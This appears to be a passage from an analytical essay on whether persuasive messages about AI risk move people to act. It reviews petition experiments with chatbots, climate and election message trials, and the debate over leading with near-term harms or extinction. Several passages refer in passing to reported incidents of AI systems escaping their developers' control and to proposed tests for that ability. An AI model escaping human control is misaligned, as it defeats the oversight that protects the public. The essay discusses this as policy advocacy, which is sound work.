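So information about an action can apparently move people to take it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because that experiment tested only this strategy for the AI. Participants also rated the model above the canvassers on every listed item, including emotion, planning and commitment, so the facts may not be what persuaded them. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

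*Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, a review of attempts to change behaviour, supports the same conclusion as the petition experiments. Programmes that targeted knowledge, beliefs or general attitudes changed behaviour least, and those that targeted access, social support or habits changed it most. However, improving access to a vaccine is very different from improving a written message, so the review offers little guidance on which of two messages to use.

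### What a correlation across 15 arms can show

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from the petition experiments that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour. As part of their case, they estimated each arm's effect on support and on signing, then checked whether the two effects were correlated across arms.

This correlation is between the averages for each arm, not between individuals' responses. People who support a petition are more likely to sign it, but that doesn't mean the message that raises support more will also attract more signatures. To judge that, a campaigner has to compare average support and signature rates across messages.

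The correlation between arms was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither of them significant. But there were only 15 arms in one and 8 in the other. A standard way to calculate the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to another scale, on which its standard error depends only on the number of arms, k:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(k − 3)

The 95% intervals in the table come from adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back. The last two rows use participants' ratings of how much they learned from the conversation.

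| Correlation between | 15 arms | 8 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Learning and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The intervals in the top row are very wide. If the true correlation were 0.5, high enough to make support a useful guide, the first experiment would have had about a 48% chance of finding a significant correlation and the second about 23%. An experiment would need 29 arms to have an 80% chance. The 48% figure is too high, because the first experiment's 15 arms share five models and three kinds of instruction, so they are not independent.

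Noise in each arm's results makes the problem worse, because it blurs any relationship between the two effects. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability for support × reliability for signing)

where reliability is the share of the variation between arms that is real. The second experiment gives a way to estimate it for signing. A test of whether the eight strategies differed produced a statistic of 22.4, when chance alone would produce about 7, so about 69% of the variation was real. If the figure for support was 90%, which is a guess, a true correlation of 0.5 would look like 0.39.

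The first experiment had only about 430 people per arm. If 40% of them signed and the real differences between arms were typically 2 points (both guesses), sampling noise would make a true correlation of 0.5 look like 0.3. But the correlation may also be inflated because both effects come from the same people, so an arm with unusually agreeable participants could score high on both.

So the correlations alone don't show that attitudes are a poor guide to action, since a moderate relationship could easily have produced them. The results for facts are better evidence because they compare randomly assigned groups and don't depend on counting arms. The ratings of learning add some evidence. In the first experiment, the interval for learning and support lies entirely above the one for learning and signing, so whatever made people feel they had learned something increased support much more than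 signatures.

*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) provides a large body of evidence on the other side. It compared 22 message variations across 317 studies and found that their relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this paper among the research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond, although its conclusion is nearly the opposite.

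The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. O'Keefe pooled many studies, which averages out much of the noise found in a comparison of 8 or 15 arms. But most variations in messages have small effects on every outcome, and small effects can look similar without one predicting the other.

O'Keefe also found that intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour and concluded that campaigners can use them to test messages. The petition experiments don't contradict this, since Hackenburg and colleagues report effects on attitudes and actions but not on stated intentions. For AI risk, O'Keefe's finding gives somewhat more reason to trust Social Change Lab's ranking by willingness to act than a ranking by changes in concern.

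### Opponents change their minds and supporters sign

Hackenburg and colleagues also divided participants by their views before the conversation. The chatbots raised support mostly among people who did not already back the petition strongly, but the increase in signing was mostly among people who did.

An invented example shows how this can make the two outcomes differ. Of 1,000 people, half are supporters. Without any message, 40% of the supporters and 4% of the others sign.

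- A factual message wins over 50 of the others. Even if the converts now sign as often as old supporters, that adds only 18 signatures (50 × 36%).
- A message that helps people plan their action changes nobody's mind but raises signing among supporters from 40% to 50%, which adds 50 signatures.

The factual message would win a trial that measured support and lose one that counted signatures.

This analysis was exploratory. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because supporters who already rate a petition 6 or 7 out of 7 have almost no room to rise, and they report that this does not account for it. If the pattern holds for AI, campaigners in countries where most people already favour regulation may learn little about mobilisation from changes in average opinion.

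A message can even raise concern and reduce action. *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?* reports an experiment from May 2016, in which the political scientists Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline worked with an environmental organisation to email 100,708 addresses from a list of women over 30. Every email argued for clean energy and linked to a petition. Some also described how climate change will harm people's health, and others how clean energy will improve it. The basic email drew 321 signatures and the one about harm drew 269, about a sixth fewer (p = 0.03). The email about benefits drew 366, though the gain over the basic version could be chance (p = 0.08). The organisation had predicted the opposite result.

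Levine and Kline think the warning about health reminded people of troubles that were already taking up their time and energy. They tested this in a survey of 526 people, 41% of whom had dealt with their own or a relative's health emergency in the past year. Among that 41%, the text about harm slightly raised concern about climate change (p = 0.08), but 18% of its readers joined a climate group's mailing list, compared with 35% of those who read the basic text. The text about harm did not reduce sign-ups among the other respondents.

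The survey had only about 70 people with health troubles in each arm. The comparison also depends on an unusual control group, which read the basic text and in which people with health troubles joined the list almost twice as often as people without. If chance partly explains that high rate, it also explains some of the fall.

The pattern did appear in other emails. In HuffPost's *Why Climate Change Rhetoric Simultaneously Succeeds and Fails*, the two researchers write that people were 17% less likely to sign after reading about threats to their own health, 15% less likely after reading about threats to their food, and 9% less likely after reading about children and the elderly in their community. They blame low mood, because the messages made people sadder and less hopeful. But in their survey of people with health troubles, the text about harm did not change hope or anxiety, so the drop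 in signatures is better established than the reason for it.

A warning about AI and unemployment might frighten people who are already short of money while making them feel less able to spend an evening at a meeting. A trial could test this by asking about money troubles before the message and comparing real sign-ups afterwards.

### From chatbots to warnings about AI

The petition experiments come closer than most to what AI campaigners want to know, but they varied how a chatbot argued for a computer-assigned petition, whereas AI risk trials usually vary the harm. Whether emotion or evidence gets more signatures for the same petition is weak evidence about whether data centres or autonomous weapons would get more. Harms may also differ more than strategies do, in both support and signatures. If so, support could predict signatures better when trials compare harms.

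The petitions included stopping nuclear war, restricting the banks that finance fossil fuels, ending the confinement of pigs, and letting asylum seekers work. None concerned extinction or job losses caused by AI. One petition, used in both experiments, came from the civil liberties group Liberty and opposed facial recognition, which is an AI harm by most definitions. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the effects as fairly consistent across the eight petitions in the first experiment. This consistency makes AI less likely to be an exception, although people probably find facial recognition cameras easier to believe in than superintelligent AI.

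Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also answer an objection, notice that someone is wavering, and ask them when they will act. Two of the three strategies that worked best for getting people to sign, planning and growing commitments, work through that kind of exchange. A paragraph about AI warfare could tell readers to "decide now when you will write to your MP", but it can't respond to their answer.

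The participants were paid to talk to the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that outside a survey, getting people to start a conversation would be a bigger obstacle than choosing what the chatbot should say. If a campaign's chatbot gets 20 extra signatures from every hundred conversations, but only a hundred people in a city agree to chat, the campaign gains only 20 signatures there.

The actions measured in these experiments required little of participants. The gap between changing minds and producing action could be wider for marches, which require more of supporters, but the experiments can't show that.

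Social Change Lab's British trial could provide a more direct test, since it measured both willingness to act and signatures on a petition for AI regulation. But breaking down the signatures by argument would give only 11 points to compare. Even before allowing for noise, a measured correlation of zero would have a confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.60. A convincing test would need dozens of messages about AI harms, with several hundred people reading each.

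### Gentle adverts and urgent ones

Some message tests ask people which message they like or which would motivate them, rather than measuring changes in attitudes. A field trial of climate adverts compared such answers with what people did. Ganga Shreedhar, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics (LSE), ran it with Joshua Hinton, Laura Thomas-Walters and the protest movement Extinction Rebellion. In focus groups before the trial, people said they preferred polite requests to urgent instructions. The team then showed adverts to more than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford, and the urgent ones did better, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026).

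The Facebook adverts invited people to a local Extinction Rebellion talk. In a factorial design, the researchers combined two tones with pictures of floods, protests or a diverse group of people. Each user saw one version during the week before the talk. In the urgent version, the researchers told people not to stand by idly, and this version worked best with a picture of a flood.

The outcome was a click on the advert, and nobody measured how many people went to the talks. Shreedhar acknowledges in an interview, *Tell, don’t ask* (2026), that a click doesn't show that someone will turn up. Glessmer (2026) points out in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”* that people may also click out of curiosity or to confirm a low opinion of the group. An urgent advert could well attract more such clicks than a polite one.

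Glessmer gives the only click rates in these accounts. The best combination of words and picture got about 2% of people to click in the most responsive city and about 1.5% in the other two, and the best combination varied from city to city. The accounts don't include the size of the urgent adverts' lead. If half of the 350,000 people saw each tone and about 1.5% clicked, a lead of only 8 clicks per 10,000 people would be statistically significant. The actual lead may have been much bigger, but the large sample isn't evidence that it was.

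Facebook's ad delivery may also have affected the comparison. Advertising platforms tend to show each advert to the people they predict will respond to it. Unless the researchers prevented this, the urgent and polite versions may have reached somewhat different people even though assignment was random.

In Shreedhar's trial, polite adverts for the talk drew fewer clicks than urgent ones. That does not show that "asking nicely backfires", as she concludes, because both kinds of advert may have brought in people who would otherwise never have heard of the talk. She suggests that a gentle tone makes an emergency harder to believe, which is plausible, but the trial did not test that explanation.

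The people in the focus groups may also have been right about themselves, since they were not the people who saw the adverts, and a polite invitation might have worked better on them. Only one or two in every hundred people who saw an advert clicked on it, and the result depends on those few. A focus group mostly reveals what people who wouldn't click think. It may be good at showing that a message irritates people, but an irritating message can still draw the most clicks.

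The same risk applies to the American MaxDiff survey, but its participants mainly chose between harms, and people may be better at judging which harms worry them than which tone would move them to act. The climate trial gives no direct reason to doubt that jobs concern Americans more than extinction does, but it gives a better reason to doubt preferences about style, for instance if people say they prefer a calm, balanced message to an angry one.

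Even there, the trial tested the focus groups' judgement on a single choice, polite or urgent. Preferences no better than a coin toss would be wrong half the time, and even fairly accurate ones would sometimes be wrong. Measuring their accuracy would take many pairs of messages, with a preference test and a count of real sign-ups for each pair. If people preferred the more effective message in 15 out of 20 pairs, chance would not readily explain the result.

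## What have larger message tests on other causes found?

Comparing messages reliably takes many texts and thousands of readers, more than the British or American studies of AI harms had. Researchers have run tests that large on climate change and elections. They mostly found that the messages differed little in effect and that their rankings changed from one outcome or election to the next.

### One climate trial, four outcomes

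*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of motivating people on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The organisers had narrowed these down from 36 ideas proposed by behavioural scientists. Many were exercises that lasted a few minutes and took more effort than reading a paragraph. The control group read a passage from a literary text.

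Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat and dairy on social media. They could then do a more effortful task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. The gains in the table are in percentage points or points on a 100-point scale.

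| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Gain over the control group | What the same exercise did to tree planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | making it feel closer in time and place | +2.3 | reduced it |
| Support for climate policies | writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6 | reduced it |
| Willingness to share the fact | reading "doom and gloom" about the consequences | +12.1 | reduced it |
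| Trees planted | none beat the control group | – | – |

A different message worked best on each of the first three outcomes, and all three of those messages led people to plant fewer trees. A campaign that measured only willingness to share would have chosen the gloomy text for its 12-point gain and missed the drop in tree planting.

The failure to increase tree planting is informative because the trial was so large, with nearly 5,000 people in each arm. If the number of pages people completed had a standard deviation of 3.3, which is a guess, the trial had 80% power to detect a gain of a fifth of a page. But 53% of the control group completed all eight pages, the maximum, so an increase was harder to produce than a fall.

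The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five of the other exercises appeared to increase tree planting. That adjustment is not very reliable, because the long exercises differed from the short ones in many ways besides length. The researchers also suggest that dwelling on the scale of the problem may have made planting a few trees seem futile.

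A third possibility is moral licensing. The tree task came after the questions about policies and sharing, so people may have felt they had already done their part. Vlasceanu and colleagues doubt this because, within every arm, people who supported climate policies more also planted more trees. That is weak evidence against licensing, since people more committed to the cause would tend to do more of both anyway.

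The gloomy text also reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change, so its effect depended on the audience as well as the outcome. Subgroup results can be unreliable even in a trial this big. The researchers' online tool shows that one exercise raised tree planting by 40% among Australians under 40, but the trial spread 979 Australians over 12 arms, so that comparison probably includes only a few dozen people per arm.

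Social Change Lab's index of willingness to act is more like the sharing question than the tree task. Its ranking of messages could therefore be quite different if the outcome were a task that took ten minutes of work.

### Two later climate tests

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 exercises on 7,624 Americans. Intentions to act rose most among participants who imagined themselves in a bad future that people could have prevented. Having participants write comments on why news headlines mattered to people they knew increased sharing of those headlines the most. Information about carbon footprints strengthened people's belief that changing their habits would have an impact, but didn't make them intend to change.

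The letter to a child did well on every main outcome, but those outcomes were all ratings or intentions. In the 63-country trial, the same kind of letter had reduced tree planting. Sinclair and colleagues tested some exercises in a second wave but compared them with the original control group, so random assignment doesn't fully protect those comparisons from bias.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. They tested 17 exercises on 31,324 Americans and measured advocacy, including letters to representatives that the researchers delivered. The most consistently effective exercise described successful climate campaigns and the happiness and friendships people can gain from taking part. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. That figure is the largest gain among several outcomes, some of which were promises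 or self-reports, so it doesn't show that letters rose by 10 points.

The winning exercise is interesting for AI campaigners because it was mainly about what action achieves. One of the exercises it outperformed presented climate change as a threat to health, which is closer to the messages about harms that AI trials have compared. An AI version of the winner might tell people how the residents of Zeewolde stopped Meta's data centre. If it beat every message about a harm, the ranking of the harms would matter less than it now seems to.

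### Hundreds of election adverts

The climate trials tested at most 17 exercises each. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 video adverts that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested in 146 experiments with about half a million Americans. The testing company, Swayable, randomly assigned people to watch one of the adverts or an unrelated public service film, such as one about smoking, and then asked how they would vote.

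The table gives the effects on voting intention in percentage points. The spread is the standard deviation of the adverts' true effects, after the researchers removed the variation expected from chance. For 2018, the table uses the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
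| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The adverts differed very little in absolute terms. In the presidential race, a good advert might add 1.1 points and a poor one 0.5. But the good one is about twice as effective, and across the three sets of elections the spread in effects was about half the average effect. Differences of that relative size matter if an advert reaches millions of people.

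The researchers then looked for features that the better adverts shared. Assistants recorded each advert's tone, its messenger, whether it stirred anger or enthusiasm, and whether it gave facts, among other features. Only one of 39 checks found a feature that predicted success in every set of elections where the researchers examined it. In both 2020 sets, "pushier" adverts did more to improve people's opinion of the candidate, a result slightly similar to that for the urgent Facebook adverts for climate talks. But the pushier election adverts didn't reliably change votes more, and the assistants often disagreed about which adverts were pushy.

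Some features predicted success in one set of elections but not in another. Within a single set, all the features the researchers had first planned to test together explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on voting. Nobody assigned features to adverts at random, so a feature could still help when everything else is equal. But the archive rules out a reliable formula that a campaigner could take from one election to the next.

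This is discouraging for anyone who wants a general rule from the AI trials, such as "lead with the environment" or "make people angry". Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* is similarly sceptical of ranking adverts by issue, though a harm is a broader feature than a tone of voice and so might predict more. The company averaged the performance of congressional adverts it had tested in 2025 by issue, but called this kind of analysis not very useful because the averages mostly reflected the quality of the campaigns' messages on each issue.

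Swayable adds that the top tenth of adverts were persuasive whatever issue they covered. It sells message tests, so it has an interest in saying that testing is necessary. Selecting the top tenth by their results also exaggerates how persuasive they are. Its point about averages is still a reasonable caution about the British trial, which probably had one text per harm.

### What testing was worth

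Testing is more valuable if nobody can predict the best advert. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that gains one vote for every $200 of advertising and pays $15,000 to make each advert and $2.50 for each test participant. When the adverts differed as much as those in the archive, the campaign did best by spending about 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing.

By testing its adverts, a campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 it would have won without testing. One with $5 million gained 15,197 on top of 25,000. The larger campaign's gain was also proportionally larger, because it could afford to make and test more adverts and show the winner to more people. AI campaign groups are far smaller than either, although a paragraph costs much less to produce than a film.

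A rough formula gives the benefit for a test of written messages. If a group picks whichever message scores highest, its expected advantage over an average message is

advantage = c × s × √[s² / (s² + e²)]

where s is the spread of the messages' true effects, e is the standard error of each result, and c depends on the number of messages (1.35 for seven). Suppose that seven messages raise petition signing by 4 points on average, with a spread of 2 points, about the same ratio as in the archive. If 25% of people sign and 200 people read each message, e is 3.1 points and the advantage is about 1.5 points. The chosen message would add 5.5 points on average instead of 4.

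With 2,000 readers per message, the advantage rises to 2.4 points. So picking a message with even a small, noisy trial is better than picking at random, though the trial often picks the wrong one. A campaigner can reasonably use the top message from a trial while doubting that its subject is the best subject.

### Can professionals pick the winner?

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) examined whether campaigners' experience can replace testing, using 172 messages on 21 issues, such as legalising cannabis and cancelling student debt. They first measured the messages' effects in an experiment with 23,167 people. Then 1,524 people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups predicted which messages would work, as did 21,247 members of the public.

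Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade. The public expected messages to have much larger effects than they did, but once the researchers allowed for that, the professionals were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the professionals had been directly involved in developing messages.

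Chance in the original experiment may explain some of these failures. The experiment produced 67,215 responses, or fewer than 400 per message. If people's opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points out of 100 (a guess), and one message was truly 2 points better than another, the experiment would rank them in the wrong order about one time in five. Even someone who knew which message was better would then seem wrong that often, though someone picking at random would seem wrong half the time.

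The messages also came from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, so someone had already judged them good enough to publish. Professionals may be better at rejecting terrible drafts than at ranking acceptable ones.

Experts did a little better in other forecasting studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than the public did. Forecasts were correlated with the results, but all groups overestimated how well the messages would work. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a similar exercise using the American part of their climate trial. Academics predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting.

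AI campaigners disagree about whether to open with jobs, data centres or extinction, and many of their arguments are forecasts of which message will work best. On this evidence, a forecaster's confidence or seniority should count for little, particularly in forecasts of what will move people to act.

### How long an effect lasts

Most of these tests measured their outcomes minutes after people saw the message. Coppock (2017) followed up 18 survey experiments and found that, on average, about half of the original effect remained after 10 days. Messages that gave people new information had longer-lasting effects than those that only drew attention to one side of an issue.

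The effect of a message can fade more quickly. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment on climate change with 2,588 people, in which 32% of the effect of a single message remained after a week, compared with 83% among people who received three messages. The extra messages didn't persuade people more at first, and their advantage had disappeared after eight weeks, with 6% to 8% of people still persuaded.

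Message effects seem to fade more slowly after the first few days. At a constant rate, a message that kept 32% of its effect after one week would keep only 3% after three weeks (0.32³) and almost none after eight. Estimates of how much remains after a month vary widely. Some messages about the scientific consensus on climate change, and some long opinion articles, have kept 40% to 50% of their effect for about that long.

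The ranking of messages can change over time if their effects fade at different rates. Suppose a message about job loss raises support for a law by 6 points and keeps 30% of that effect after a month, because it mostly reminds people of a worry they already had. A message with unfamiliar facts about data centres raises support by 4 points and keeps 60%. After a month, the jobs message has an effect of 1.8 points and the data centre message 2.4. These numbers are invented, and Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether some messages fade faster than others.

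Fading concern matters more for a march in three weeks' time than for a signature given straight after reading, because turnout at the march depends on how much concern people still feel. A campaign could ask for a small act immediately and send another message shortly before the march.

### When opponents answer

Participants in a message trial usually hear only one side, but outside the trial a technology company may reply that its data centres run on clean power, or that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review that pools earlier experiments, found that evidence that a policy fails lowers support for it about as much as evidence that it works raises support. The pooled studies can't show what happens when people hear both sides in everyday life, but they give no reason to assume that the campaign's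 message will have more influence.

Replies from opponents could change the ranking of messages as well as shrink their effects, because some messages are probably easier to answer than others. A data centre's owner can answer a claim about its water use with a different figure, but a company would find it awkward to dispute a story about a child harmed by a chatbot. Warnings of extinction may be the easiest to answer, since a critic can dismiss them as science fiction. But people have heard that reply so often that the low scores for extinction may already include its effect.

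Researchers could find out by showing a random half of each arm a short reply from a company before offering the petition, then checking which message keeps most of its lead.

### When people can scroll past

Survey participants are paid to read. On a phone, most people who receive a campaign's message give it a second or two. The effect on everyone it reaches is therefore roughly

effect per person reached = share who stop to read × effect on those readers

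Suppose a text about weapons raises the signing rate among its readers by 5 percentage points, and one about jobs raises it by 3. If 10% of people stop to read the weapons text and 25% stop to read the jobs text, then for every thousand people shown each one, the weapons text produces 5 extra signatures and the jobs text 7.5. A survey that makes everyone read to the end would favour the weapons text. The people who stop are also likely to be people who already care, whereas a survey measures the effect on everyone.

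*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* reports that 2020 election adverts for races below the presidency moved votes by 1.5 points in surveys but by an estimated 0.015 points in real campaigns, a difference of a factor of about 100. The campaign estimate is rough and relies on earlier research into television advertising, but even if it is several times too low, survey effects are a very poor forecast of real ones.

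Hewitt and colleagues assume that every advert's effect shrinks by the same proportion between a survey and a real campaign, which would preserve the ranking. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this, because it would mean running many different adverts in real campaigns and measuring each one's effect. AI campaigners who use a survey ranking rely on the same assumption.

### What the news may have changed

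The American ranking of AI messages dates from October 2025 and the British one from March 2026. Both came before the widely reported AI incidents and the surge of public attention to AI risk in the second half of 2026.

Results can go out of date quickly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers found that a message appealing to reciprocity made Americans more willing to follow health advice. When they tested it again about two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions, it had no significant effect. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* gives two possible reasons, which a single repeat can't distinguish: the first result was a fluke, or people had made up their minds about the pandemic in the meantime.

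Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which researchers had tested policy adverts twice, six months apart. The adverts that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. So a particular message may stay more effective than others for months, even though general rules about which messages work fail from one election to the next. It is harder to say whether this would hold through a series of AI incidents, because news coverage of the policies in those adverts may have changed much less.

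The extinction message ranked last, and this is the AI result most likely to have changed. If people rejected the warning because they found it unbelievable, reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control could make it more credible. The Engagious dial tests in the summer of 2026 suggest this, although they did not use random assignment. If people reject the warning because they avoid thinking about death, the incidents may have made little difference. Repeating the British or American study would also help show which explanation is right.

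The messages about children may have worked partly because the American survey took place two months after news of Adam Raine's death, when the danger was fresh in people's minds. The environmental argument could become more effective as the growing number of local campaigns gives people more ways to act, or less effective because the facts about water and electricity are new to fewer readers. How well a message about jobs works probably depends on whether people have seen AI replace anyone they know.

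Rising concern could also make messages in general appear to change opinion less, because people who are already very worried can't become much more worried. But in the petition experiments with chatbots, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. If the incidents have increased the number of supporters, a message that changes fewer minds than it did in 2025 might still collect more signatures.

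Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines did little to distract people from present harms probably depends less on the news. It held across several months of 2024, but the public had seen much less of either kind of harm then than it has now.

A repeat should use the original texts and questions, and include the messages that did badly. Even then, the small size of the British trial would limit what the repeat could show about change. With about 290 readers per argument and a signing rate of 25%, the original gap between two arguments has a standard error of 3.6 points. Because that uncertainty would remain, even a repeat with a million readers would have 80% power only for a change in the gap of about 10 points or more. It would still measure the current gap very precisely, which is more useful to a campaigner choosing a message now than knowing how the gap has changed.

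## Should campaigners choose their message by these results?

A campaigner could accept that extinction came last in both the British and the American rankings and still lead with it. The rankings describe the average member of the public, and a campaign may care more about reaching politicians or finding a few dedicated volunteers. Much of the dispute over what to lead with is also about what people do after signing something, which the AI trials didn't measure.

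### From near harms to rules for larger ones

Trippenbach and colleagues expect near-term harms, such as lost jobs or a child hurt by a chatbot, to bring in more people and make AI an election issue. AI was not much of an election issue in June 2025, when people surveyed by the Seismic Foundation ranked it below war, climate change and unemployment among society's problems. Complaints about AI from many different groups would give politicians a reason to pass rules, some of which would also guard against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues call this pressure "policy demand".

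The paper's main example is suicides linked to chatbots. A government could respond by making companies test AI systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for damage. The same auditors could later check whether a system would help someone build a weapon. The paper compares this process to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one lasting agenda.

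Trippenbach and colleagues admit that none of this is automatic. A government might set an age limit for chatbots, which would reassure parents without creating any auditors. Companies might also persuade people that the whole campaign is a moral panic. They argue that campaigners must therefore keep presenting each near-term harm as evidence that AI needs wider rules.

There are precedents, though they are weaker than they look. In Britain, the death of the teenager Molly Russell, who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped to bring about the Online Safety Act, and the government has since extended the act to AI chatbots. So a law prompted by one harm can be extended to related harms, but loss of control over AI is much less closely related. In 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots and another that makes the leading AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic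 risks. Public anger about chatbots may have helped the second law, but legislators were evidently interested in catastrophic risk without the chatbot cases, since they had passed a stronger bill on it the year before, which the governor vetoed.

### Would the recruits come along?

The argument depends on an untested premise, that people who join a campaign over jobs or data centres will later back measures against catastrophic risk. They might, since they would be paying attention to AI and would probably trust the campaign more than the companies.

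In Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers*, organisers call for a weekend of protests in at least 30 countries. They connect data centres with layoffs, surveillance and automated weapons, but they also accuse technology bosses of pushing "AI hype". Someone who already thinks AI is mostly hype may take a warning about superintelligence as more advertising for AI.

Such a person could still support a halt to building data centres, which would slow the most advanced AI whatever their reasons for supporting it. They would have less reason to care about a compulsory test of whether a new AI system can escape its developers' control. So carry-over may depend more on which measure is proposed than on whether recruits come to share the campaigner's fears.

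Local anger can also lead to demands unrelated to AI. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, residents who opposed a data centre collected at least 500 signatures for a ballot question on whether the township should elect two more supervisors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is a sensible response to a board that won't listen, but it adds no pressure for rules on AI.

The only direct evidence on carry-over is anecdotal. It comes from the assembly that ended the February march in London, and people who were there disagree about what happened. PauseAI, the international group that PauseAI UK belongs to, said that people who had come because of present harms arrived at the demand for a pause on their own. One attendee says that nobody changed their mind, that each table listed its worries, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march began.

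### A trial of carry-over

What matters to a campaign whose real aim is to prevent catastrophe is

backers of the measure = share who join × share of joiners who back the measure

In an invented example, 10% of people who get an email about jobs join the campaign's mailing list, and 20% of those later sign a petition for compulsory tests of whether AI systems can escape control. That makes 20 signatures per thousand emails. An email about extinction gets only 4% to join, but 60% of those sign, which makes 24 signatures per thousand. The jobs email recruits two and a half times as many people but produces fewer signatures. It would produce more if over 24% of its recruits signed.

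A campaign could measure both parts by randomly sending people an email about jobs, one about extinction, or a plain invitation that mentions no harm. A month later, it would send the same petition about escape tests to everyone who had joined. It should count each group's signatures as a share of everyone first emailed in that group, because comparing only the people who joined would undo the random assignment.

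The trial could also test whether campaigners can build the connection that Trippenbach and colleagues call for. Before sending the petition, the campaign would send a random half of the people who joined an explanation of how the lack of testing that let a chatbot harm a child could also let a more powerful system do far worse. The other half would get ordinary campaign news. If the explanation made no difference, the campaign would need a better one or a different recruiting message.

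Detecting a difference between 20 and 24 backers per thousand takes about 21,000 people per email. That is too many for a paid survey, but Levine and Kline's clean energy experiment used a list of about 100,000 addresses.

A group that already has recruits could start with a smaller test. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to a protest about misinformation, surveillance, data centres and other present harms, and its form lets them choose a bloc, such as climate or trade union. Pull The Plug could randomly split those who agreed to further contact, send half an appeal about catastrophic risk and half an appeal about data centres, then compare how many in each group sign and how many unsubscribe. The test would show how willing existing supporters are to act on catastrophic risk, but not whether a different message would have recruited better supporters.

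### Why PauseAI keeps extinction at the centre

PauseAI agrees that politicians need public pressure. It reports that a member of the European Parliament told the group she shared its view but couldn't act without public support. It disagrees with Trippenbach and colleagues about what the public should ask for.

Volunteers in PauseAI's Australian branch keep extinction as their core message to politicians and journalists. When someone brings up data centres, the volunteers try to stick to the facts and return to extinction. Yet one of the branch's founding directors estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI.

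Campaigners on either side could use that estimate. It shows that a group can talk about extinction and still attract people with other worries, which weakens the claim that the subject drives them away. It also suggests that many of these people join for other reasons. If one person in ten in the general public cares about extinction more than any other AI harm, that tenth would have to join at nine times the rate of everyone else to supply the other half of the members. But a group known for talking about extinction would be expected to attract such people at a high rate, so the rate doesn't show that the message is good at creating new activists.

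The rankings don't contradict what PauseAI does with politicians, because the participants were ordinary adults reading a sentence or a short text, whereas a politician can ask questions for half an hour. ControlAI, a small campaign group, used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. ControlAI ran no comparison, so they might have signed up just as readily over harm to children. But its success counts against the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that policymakers won't act until people are mobilised around everyday harms, unless "act" means passing a law.

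A group whose members mostly joined over their water bills may also drift into campaigning about water bills, because those members will expect it to. Some people sympathetic to PauseAI's aims worry more broadly that skilled politicians or the AI companies will turn whatever public pressure a movement creates to their own purposes. That could happen to a movement built on extinction too, but a single clear demand is probably harder to redirect than a long list of grievances.

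### A few committed people

Petitions need many people who care a little, but somebody has to write the petition, book the hall and keep visiting the politician. An average treatment effect doesn't show how many people of that kind a message produces. In this invented example, 10,000 people read each message:

| | Message about jobs | Message about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who sign | 600 | 100 |
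| Extra people who become regular volunteers | 5 | 20 |
| Signatures the volunteers collect, at 50 each | 250 | 1,000 |
| Total extra signatures | 850 | 1,100 |

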